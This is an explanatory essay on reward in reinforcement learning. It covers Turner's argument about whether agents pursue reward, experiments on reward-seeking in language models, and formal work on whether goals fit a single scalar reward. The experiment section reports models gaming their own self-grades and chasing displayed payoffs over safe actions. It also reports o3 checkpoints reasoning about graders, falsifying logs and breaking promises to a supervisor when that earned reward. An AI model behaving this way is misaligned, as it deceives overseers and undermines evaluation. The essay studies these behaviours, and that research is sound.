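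Another reply cites theorems showing that most reinforcement learning algorithms produce a policy that maximises reward, given unlimited time in a finite environment that the agent explores fully. Turner accepts the theorems but thinks they have no bearing on real agents, which can't explore fully. A robot that tried every possible action, for example, would soon destroy itself. He adds that if the theorems described people, everyone would end up crossing the world to take cocaine.

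Developers, at least, do optimise for reward when they compare algorithms and settings partly by how much reward the resulting policies earn, and keep the best. This is a second round of selection in addition to the updates, though Turner's answer to the selection argument applies here too.

In a later comment under *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes defines the reward function as "whatever function occupies this particular slot" in a given algorithm. How the trained agent relates to that function is a separate question, and the answer depends on the algorithm. The agent may pursue the reward, ignore it or have no representation of it.

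A related distinction is between a success metric, which a learning process uses to score outcomes, and target states, which are the outcomes that the agent's actions aim at. For someone who likes ice cream, eating it is a target state, and the brain's reward signal supplies the success metric. Learning can therefore optimise reward without the agent pursuing it. Once developers stop updating a chatbot, the metric is no longer used, and the model acts on whatever target states it has acquired. An agent that keeps learning still needs the metric, for example to decide whether to try something new or stay with what has worked.

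### Why reward hacking doesn't settle it

Language models often find ways to score highly without doing what their developers intended. Turner has since argued that this doesn't count against his view, though it appears to, because "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. In the first, a model exploits a badly specified task, for example by writing the expected test results into its code instead of solving the problem. In the second, it pursues the reward signal itself, for example by rewriting its reward function to return the highest possible number. Nearly all observed cases are of the first kind.

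A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it aims at reward either. "To get a higher reward, I should do X" might express a desire for reward, but it might also be loose wording for doing well, an imitation of texts about AI, or a step towards some other goal. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a pretrained language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about it from the start.

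### Experiments on language models

Giving a model control of its own reward reliably produces high rewards. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports a test in which Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B graded its own work on a summarization task. When the grades served as the reward, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When training ignored the model's grades of its own work, they were too high but didn't inflate further. The update rule is enough to explain this result, because rewarding high grades makes them more likely whether or not the model represents reward as a goal.

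*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) trained models on simulated money tasks in which they could see a measure of their reward, such as a balance or a score. The models learned to chase the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in areas outside their training, and followed the display wherever the researchers redirected it. Models that never saw the display stayed honest. The training contained nothing about safety, yet a trained model would abandon a safe action it otherwise always took if the display rewarded an unsafe one. It went back to the safe action when the researchers hid the display. These results fit Turner's account of the mechanism, since training strengthened a response to something the model could see. They fit less well with his expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive.

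#### Reasoning about graders in o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities and preceded any safety training. They found that the model reasoned more as training progressed about how something outside the described task might score or monitor it. On alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because reasoning about oversight also increased on a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

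On a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, later training reduced such reasoning from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Where it fell sharply, Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model's reasons changed or it just stopped writing them down.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test, in which the model is instructed to give one kind of number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that another kind will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It did not follow the hint when the field was called "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that this would be misaligned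 or that a human would review its reasoning.

#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Prompts like these have a weakness, because a model may treat the hint as a trap and do what it thinks the testers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this by changing the model's beliefs through further training. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents about what a grader rewards and what someone else wants, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version the grader might reward one way of building a list in Python while users prefer another, and in the other version the preferences are swapped. The measure is how much more often the model uses a style f when the grader is the one that favours it:

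$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader: } f,\ \text{users: not } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader: not } f,\ \text{users: } f)$$

The disagreement between the grader and users about f matters because a model that learned only that the grader likes f might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

The researchers applied the method to four o3 checkpoints and 14 coding tests. On average, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

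The team also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish the job only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
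| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw the documents. Most of the gap therefore comes from the other condition, in which the model became far more honest when it believed honesty earned reward. A second test, on falsifying reports, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On the list-building style, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. They also trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but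 the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about what earns reward. However, the evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model, and the fictional documents may have changed the model in other ways.

They also don't show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might aim at reward for the whole episode, at reinforcement of each action, or at deployment regardless of reward. The first two can conflict, because training makes even a highly rewarded response less likely if its reward is below the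 model's usual level.

Whether a model aims at reward affects how it trades off objectives when developers combine several rewards. A model that aimed at the total reward would trade one objective for another at whatever rate it believed the grader used, and would change its behaviour if that belief changed. A model that instead acted on habits formed in training would make whatever trade-offs those habits produced, which might not match the weights in the reward function.

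## Can every goal be written as a single reward number?

Developers who add several rewards into one total assume that a single number can express everything they want. Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis states this assumption in general form: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If the hypothesis is right, anyone who cares about several things could in principle find a reward function that trades them off exactly as they would.

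Researchers have since proved which goals can be written as a single reward number. Some ordinary goals can't, such as maximizing profit while keeping average pollution under a limit.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) goes further than the reward hypothesis by proposing that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. In the paper's example, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company.

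This is a claim about where abilities come from, so it could be true even if some goals had no reward function. But it also assumes that reward is a single number. Silver and colleagues argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They accept that methods designed for several objectives may suit particular applications, but think a solution to the general problem would cover those cases too.

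Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that vector rewards, not scalar ones, are the general case. A scalar reward is a vector reward with one entry, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars, but not the reverse. Three of them, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, report in the blog post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

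Their main technical objection is that a weighted sum can miss the best compromise. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for speed and safety. With weights of w and 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights give the balanced route the highest total. A customer who judges each delivery by the lower of its two scores might still want that route. A robot that tossed a coin between the two extreme routes would average 0.5 on both objectives, but every delivery would be worth 0 to that customer.

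A scalar reward can still work for this customer, because the robot's designer can wait until the delivery ends and then give the lower of the two scores as the reward. But another customer might judge the robot by the lower of its two long-run averages, and so prefer the coin toss. No reward for a single delivery can express that preference, because the averages depend on all the deliveries together. Vamplew and colleagues call the first customer's standard expected scalarised return and the second's scalarised expected return. They point out that an agent whose rewards arrive already combined can only pursue the first.

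Vamplew and colleagues also list practical drawbacks of combining rewards at the end. The agent learns slowly because it gets no feedback until then. In an unpredictable environment, it also has to track its score on each objective so far, because its best next move may depend on those scores. And if people's priorities change, an agent that has seen only the total has to learn again from new rewards, while one that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once. These are good reasons to keep rewards separate during training, but they don't show that a single number can't express the goal. Vamplew and colleagues note that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is not about efficiency.

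### Goals as preferences over histories

To decide whether a single reward number can express every goal, we first need to define a goal without mentioning reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories. A history is the sequence of everything an agent has observed and done so far. Because chance usually plays a part, a policy leads to a lottery, which is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. One policy is better than another if, from some point in time onwards, its lottery is always preferred.

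The reward functions considered here are Markov, meaning they give each step a number based only on the latest observation and action. The discount factor may vary from step to step, so the definition covers tasks that end, tasks that go on forever and tasks with ordinary discounting. The question is which preferences have a Markov reward function that ranks policies in the same order.

A goal can be written as a single reward number if it satisfies five axioms. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to found the modern theory of expected utility.

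*Completeness* requires that, given any two lotteries, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, as someone might be between an apple and a banana. It rules out having no view at all, which some philosophers think is the right response to a choice between justice and mercy.

*Transitivity* rules out cycles. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate must also prefer the apple to the chocolate.

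*Independence* concerns lotteries that share a part. Suppose two coins have the same chance of landing heads. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, because both coins give the same thing on tails.

*Continuity* requires that, when three outcomes are ranked, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For example, a taxi passenger prefers a fast, safe ride to a slow, safe one, and prefers either to a crash. There must then be some probability of a crash, perhaps one in a billion, at which the passenger is indifferent between the slow ride and a gamble on the fast one. A passenger who would accept no added risk for a faster ride violates continuity.

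Bowling and colleagues added the last axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that adding the same step t before each of two histories multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. For example, if t is a minute's wait and γ(t) is 0.9, a good day's work is still better than a bad one after the wait, but the preference is a tenth weaker. If γ(t) is 1 and a robot has an even chance of a good day or a bad one, it makes no difference whether the wait would come before the good day or the bad one.

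Lotteries can define "strength of preference" without first assigning numbers to outcomes. If someone is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, then A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D.

### What the theorem delivers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies the first four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each history, and the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher average u. The reward for each step can then be the change in u from adding that step to the history. But this change may depend on everything that happened earlier, so computing it may require a complete record of the past.

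The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, and a short calculation shows how. In terms of utility, it requires that for any histories A and B,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big],$$

where t·A is the history A with step t placed in front. Moving the terms around gives

$$u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A) = u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)\,u(B).$$

The left side mentions only A and the right side only B, so the quantity must be the same for every history. It depends on nothing but the step t, and can serve as the reward r(t). Then

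$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is the usual formula for a return: the reward now plus the discounted return from the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove the converse too. A preference has a matching Markov reward if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

The preference determines the reward function except for its scale. Doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged, but adding a constant to the reward at every step may change it. For example, a bonus for each move can make wandering worthwhile for a warehouse robot. The preference also determines the discount factors, so a designer who accepts the axioms can't choose them separately.

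The theorem also applies when the goals are a designer's rather than the agent's. The reward then depends on what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes.

### A goal with a constraint

Many practical goals have the form "get as much of one thing as possible while keeping another above a limit". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a small example of such a goal that violates two of the axioms. An agent chooses L or R twice, so there are four possible histories, and each history has a total for each of two rewards, r₁ and r₂. For a delivery robot, r₁ could be the number of parcels delivered and r₂ the change in battery charge.

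| History | r₁ (parcels) | r₂ (charge) |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected value of r₁ while keeping the expected value of r₂ at zero or above. Any lottery that meets the constraint is better than any that doesn't.

Suppose option A gives an even chance of RL or RR, and option B gives LL for certain. A is better because it meets the constraint and B does not. If we replace each option with a lottery that gives the original option half the time and RR the other half, independence requires the lottery containing A to be better than the one containing B.

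| Lottery | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Instead, the preference reverses. B was worse only because it drained the battery, and the added chance of RR offsets that. Both mixtures now meet the constraint, and the one with B delivers twice as many parcels. Independence fails because the constraint applies to an average over the whole lottery, so what happens in one branch affects what is acceptable in another.

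Continuity fails as well. Consider three options, ranked from best to worst. The best is A, with an expected r₁ of 0.5. The middle option is an even chance of LR or RR, which meets the constraint but delivers nothing. The worst is LR for certain, which breaks the constraint. (The printed version of the example mistakenly names RR as the worst option, though RR meets the constraint.) Continuity requires some mixture of A and LR that is exactly as good as the middle option. But A only just meets the constraint, so even a tiny chance of LR pushes the average charge below zero and makes the mixture worse than the middle option. With no chance of LR, the mixture is just A, which is better than the middle option, so no mixture is exactly as good.

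A designer might try to replace the constraint with a weighted term and reward the agent with r₁ + λr₂. LL and RL are then worth 1 − λ, and RR is worth λ. The agent does best by always delivering and draining the battery if λ is below 0.5, and by always recharging if λ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all these options tie, including those that break the constraint. The policy the designer wants, an even split between delivering and recharging, is therefore never the only best one. A developer has the same kind of goal if they want the most helpful chatbot that gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time.

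### Goals that depend on the past

Before the theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the question in terms of behaviour in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer who can communicate a task to a learning agent only through a Markov reward function. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths the agent could take. For each kind of task, they found cases that no Markov reward can express.

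One of their counterexamples involves two states. Alice wants Bob to take action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. But taking action 2 in the left state means Bob never reaches the right state. A policy that differs from Alice's only in the right state therefore earns the same reward, so no reward function can make Alice's policy better.

In the more interesting counterexample, Bob goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants him to use a different colour in each room, but doesn't mind which goes where. Suppose a reward function makes both red–blue and blue–red optimal. Then each colour is a best choice in each room, because an optimal policy uses it there. Pressing red in both rooms is therefore optimal too, which Alice doesn't want. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on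 a grid where the state is only Bob's position.

Such cases are common, at least in small random environments. Abel and colleagues sampled sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets for which no reward function made all the acceptable policies equally good and better than the rest. The share of sets with such a reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets have a suitable reward function if the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each one is better than every unacceptable policy.

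"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also gives an efficient method for finding a reward function when one exists. The method calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. A policy's value is then the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies, so the task's requirements become a list of linear equations and inequalities that a standard program can solve or show to be impossible. A reward function found for one environment may not work in another, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

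Bowling and colleagues answer each counterexample differently. When Bob never reaches the state, the two policies produce identical histories, so under their definition of a goal, neither policy can be preferred to the other. The button example violates the fifth axiom. Alice prefers blue in room 2 if she pressed red in room 1, and red if she pressed blue. Under that axiom, placing the same step before two histories can shrink the preference between them or leave it unchanged, but can't reverse it, because γ(t) is never negative.

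The answer explains what goes wrong, but "always move in the same direction" is still a reasonable goal. The practical remedy is to give the reward function more information. If the state includes the colour of the last button, a reward of 1 for each change of colour expresses the task exactly. Language models mostly have this information already, because their state is usually the whole text so far and their reward can depend on anything in the finished response. Constraints on averages are harder to express, because the average over all responses can't be determined from any one response.

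### Several objectives, risk and possibility

The number of goals that fail the test depends partly on how much a reward function has to get right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that the problem is nearly trivial if a task is just one desired policy. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for taking that action makes the policy optimal. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to favour the better of two imperfect ones.

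They prove that, by this standard, a goal that combines several rewards has a matching scalar Markov reward only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of them with fixed weights. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out maximising the lowest-scoring objective, maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. It also rules out a lexicographic order, in which a second objective matters only when policies tie on the first.

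A weighted sum can't express the goal of maximizing the return of the worst-off objective. Suppose two policies have expected returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third mixes them evenly for (0.5, 0.5). The mixture has the highest minimum, but any weighted sum gives it a value halfway between the other two, so it can't rank above both. A weighted sum also can't reproduce a lexicographic order that puts safety before comfort if the agent may mix its actions in any proportion, because differences in safety can then be too small for any fixed weight. If safety has 1,000 times the weight of comfort, a policy that is 0.001 safer still scores lower than one with 2 more points of comfort. In a finite environment, a large enough weight would work if the agent never acted at random, because differences in safety would then have a smallest possible size.

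The result resembles economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining several people's preferences. If each member's preferences and the group's follow expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In both cases, the objectives can be combined consistently only if the exchange rate between each pair is fixed.

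Skalse and Abate also consider risk aversion. Many people would prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this with a utility that grows more and more slowly, such as the square root. The certain 5 then has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble an average utility of 1.66. A Markov reward can't reproduce this utility because the reward for each step would have to depend on the total so far, since one more unit adds 1 to the square root when the total is 0 but only 0.05 when it is 100. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards with the same discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all possible paths alike, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. None of the standard risk-averse utilities is a rescaled and shifted copy of the return.

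This limit comes partly from the fixed discount factor. If the original rewards are never negative and are not discounted, the utility 1 − e^(−αG), where G is the total reward and α is a positive constant, satisfies all five of Bowling and colleagues' axioms. Each step with original reward r gets a new reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and its own discount factor of e^(−αr). Adding the running total to the state handles other forms of risk aversion. Silver and colleagues were therefore right that a single number can represent many attitudes to risk, provided that the reward function has access to the running total.

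Other attitudes to risk conflict with independence, and memory does not resolve the conflict. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from each option in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires the same choice both times.

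The last group of tasks, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what an agent could do. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey this without ever going back, so a reward for returning would be wrong. In any one environment, a designer can work out which states have no way back and penalise those. But these states differ between environments, and except in trivial cases no ordinary reward function works in every environment. People often use reinforcement learning because they don't know the environment in detail, so a list of such states made in advance isn't much help.

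### Objectives with different discount rates

A weighted sum can also fail when every objective is an ordinary discounted reward. Suppose an agent values X and Y equally today, but discounts X by a factor of 0.5 per step and Y by 0.9. It must choose between a unit of X now and a unit of Y one step later. X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.9, so X is better. If both options are delayed by three steps, X is worth 0.5³ = 0.125 and Y is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so Y is better.

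No single Markov reward can produce this reversal, because waiting three steps adds the same steps before both options and so can't change which one is preferred. Because of this reversal, an agent that adds the two values at each moment will plan to wait for Y but take X when the time comes.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, works through a similar case about procrastination. Each day an agent can either play, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or work, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives these values:

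| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. He assumes that each objective and the combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that preferences about tomorrow stay the same when tomorrow comes, and that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must then be a weighted sum with fixed weights. After one step, the play part of the sum is multiplied by 0.5 and the work part by 0.9, but the total must be multiplied by a single factor,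 which would have to equal both. An ordinary weighted sum works if all the discount factors are the same. Language-model training usually avoids the conflict by not discounting.

When the discount factors differ, the solution is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at each step. After a day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent now keeps to its plan. This requires only one extra number per objective.

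The weight of work relative to play then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 every day, so after ten days it is about 357 times what it was at the start. Pitis acknowledges the drawback that the agent is consistent only because its first-day preferences govern all later ones. If the days were generations, he notes, people would be carrying out their ancestors' wishes. He suggests a compromise in which the weights drift back towards current preferences, which makes the agent slightly inconsistent. How to strike that balance is a moral question outside the scope of his theorem.

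### What each side can conclude

Bowling and colleagues give the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. Their theorem does not show whether human goals meet those conditions, and they present it as neither a proof nor a refutation of the hypothesis.

Sutton's side can fairly conclude that having many objectives does not by itself rule out a single reward. A taxi company may care about safety, punctuality and energy use, but if its preferences satisfy the axioms, one reward function captures every trade-off it would make. People's inconsistent choices don't refute the hypothesis on their own either, because people can fail to act on their goals. The other side can conclude that vector rewards express more than scalar ones. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, vector Markov rewards can express any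 set of acceptable deterministic policies, including sets that no scalar reward can.

Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra goals always violate at least one of their axioms. The dispute is then about whether the goal or the axiom is at fault, and the answer probably differs from axiom to axiom. Few people would defend a goal with cyclical preferences, but laws commonly limit average pollution. The fifth axiom seems the least important in practice, because its violations often disappear when the state records more of the past.

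Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate the axioms in two places. They accept that having many drives is not a problem in itself, because a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and other drives, and the state can record which matters most at the moment. This weakens the earlier argument by Vamplew and colleagues that pain and hunger can't share one signal because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait.

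Their stronger argument concerns limits that an animal must not cross. A bacterium has to keep its temperature and acidity within bounds, and going further inside the bounds earns it nothing extra. They compare this to gathering food within a "survival budget" of risk, which violates independence because it constrains an average, like the robot's battery. They are right about the budget, but an animal that overheats dies whatever its average temperature, and a reward that stops at death can express that without breaking any axiom.

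Hamidi and Deacon also claim that completeness fails for an organism's ultimate goal, which they take to be surviving and reproducing. They point out that evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. But this example compares species, while the axiom concerns one agent's preferences between its own possible histories. A goal of simply staying viable does rank those histories, because all the ones in which the agent survives are equally good and better than the rest.

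*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues more directly against completeness. It gives examples of pairs that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. The reward hypothesis is the third of its dogmas, after the field's focus on environments over agents and its treatment of learning as a search for a final solution. The paper proposes dropping the first two entirely and keeping the reward hypothesis in a more careful form, as a tool with known limits. It argues that anyone who writes down a Markov reward function is forcing the goal to fit all five axioms, and should ask each time whether that is appropriate.

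Some researchers would replace reward altogether. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes that agents plan directly from goals and constraints, because it holds that adding everything into a reward makes their behaviour hard to interpret. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, take the milder view that reward is one of several languages for goals. In this view, a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for. They also stress that Bowling and colleagues' way of linking preferences to policies is just one reasonable choice, so a different choice could lead to different axioms.

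A reward function returns a number for every history, including histories that its designer does not know how to compare. For example, its weights set how much justice a given amount of happiness is worth even if the designer has no view on the matter, and the agent will act on those weights.

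## Can rewards that share no common scale coexist?

Two rewards, such as helpfulness and safety, can coexist in one agent without a common scale. The agent can keep them as a vector and prefer any response that scores higher on both. But if one response is more helpful and another is safer, the vector alone doesn't determine which is better. The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of responses unranked. A complete ranking requires an exchange rate between the rewards or a rule for which one takes priority.

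### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Sometimes two rewards differ only in their units. A delivery company measures delays in minutes and fuel in euros. If a driver's time costs €30 an hour, a ten-minute delay costs €5, and the company can add that to the fuel bill. Governments make similar conversions. *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* describes how analysts express costs and benefits in dollars, or in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of life for less if the person is in poor health. People may dispute the conversion rate, but once they agree on one, they can calculate a total for every option.

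Two values are incommensurable if no common unit can measure both, as the philosopher Ruth Chang defines the term in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. The word goes back to the Pythagoreans' discovery that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. Real numbers now measure both lengths, as 1 and √2, so Chang doesn't count them as genuinely incommensurable. Justice and mercy are a more plausible example, since there seems to be no unit that measures both.

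Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang stresses that every comparison is made in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. For example, chalk and cheese are easy to compare for taste. Some philosophers also call incomparable options "incommensurable", which is one reason people often confuse incomparability with incommensurability.

A person may also give one value strict priority over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports the philosopher James Griffin's definition of "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. A developer who would accept no loss of safety for any gain in helpfulness gives safety this kind of priority. No exchange rate between the two values describes this priority, but it ranks every pair of options, and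 both values may be perfectly measurable.

Chang mainly argues that options can be comparable even if the values they bear are incommensurable. Her example compares a state's policy of proportional punishment, which is just, with a parking attendant's decision not to write someone a ticket, which is merciful. The policy clearly does more for the state's political legitimacy, and we can see this without a unit of justice or mercy. A very good instance of one value will usually be comparable with a very poor instance of another. But if two options are incomparable, no common unit can measure them, because a common unit would rank them.

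*The Specification Trap* (2025) overlooks this distinction. It starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Incommensurability alone doesn't imply this. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy its axioms has a utility function, even if their values share no common unit. Berlin's claim would rule out such a function only if it also made some options incomparable.

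An agent with several objectives may still be able to compare its options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a shopper choosing between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. One shopper may judge the two bundles equally good, while another may have no view about how they compare. Both are offered the same fruit, so the difference comes from their preferences.

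### The small-improvement argument

Someone who can't choose between two options may think that they are equally good. Philosophers test this by improving one of them slightly.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to stop taking sleeping pills. Response A gives a detailed week-by-week schedule. Response B gives only general principles and asks the user to see a doctor first. A judge finds A more helpful and B safer, and doesn't think either is better overall. A third response, A+, gives the same schedule as A in a clearer table, and the judge thinks it is better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also have to be better than B, but the judge still doesn't think it is. So A and B are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incomparable.

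The argument is at least as old as the 1950s. In the best-known version, the philosopher Joseph Raz compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, and argues that a slightly better legal career need not be better than the musical one. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley says that a person who has no preference between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap.

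A reward model can't represent such a gap, because it gives each response one score. Suppose judges split evenly between A and B, and evenly between A+ and B, but choose A+ over A 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the even splits require all three responses to have the same score, while the last result requires A+ to score about 2.9 points higher than A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are −0.66 for A, 0 for B and 0.66 for A+. These scores predict that judges will choose A+ over B 66% of the time, and over A only 79% of the time. The model therefore predicts a preference for A+ over B that the judges don't have, and understates their preference for A+ over A.

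*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) traces this problem to how developers collect preferences. Annotators usually have to pick one of two answers and can't say that the two are incomparable, so an annotator who sees the same pair twice may pick differently each time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant learning from her choices will then treat her as imperfectly rational, even if her judgement is sound. This could affect safety as well as accuracy. In the model they build on, an assistant that is too certain of what a person wants, and treats her as irrational, has less reason to let her overrule it or switch it off.

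#### Is the judge only unsure?

One objection is that one response might really be better, or the two might be equally good, and the judge only needs more information to tell. Wang replies with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Even if the student had known exactly what each choice would lead to, he might still have found neither better. Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers disagree.

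"Better" may instead be vague, like "bald". It may then be neither true nor false that A is better than B, whereas if the two are incomparable, it is false. *The small improvement argument* (2008) and Gustafsson (2013) both argue that the test can't distinguish vagueness from incomparability.

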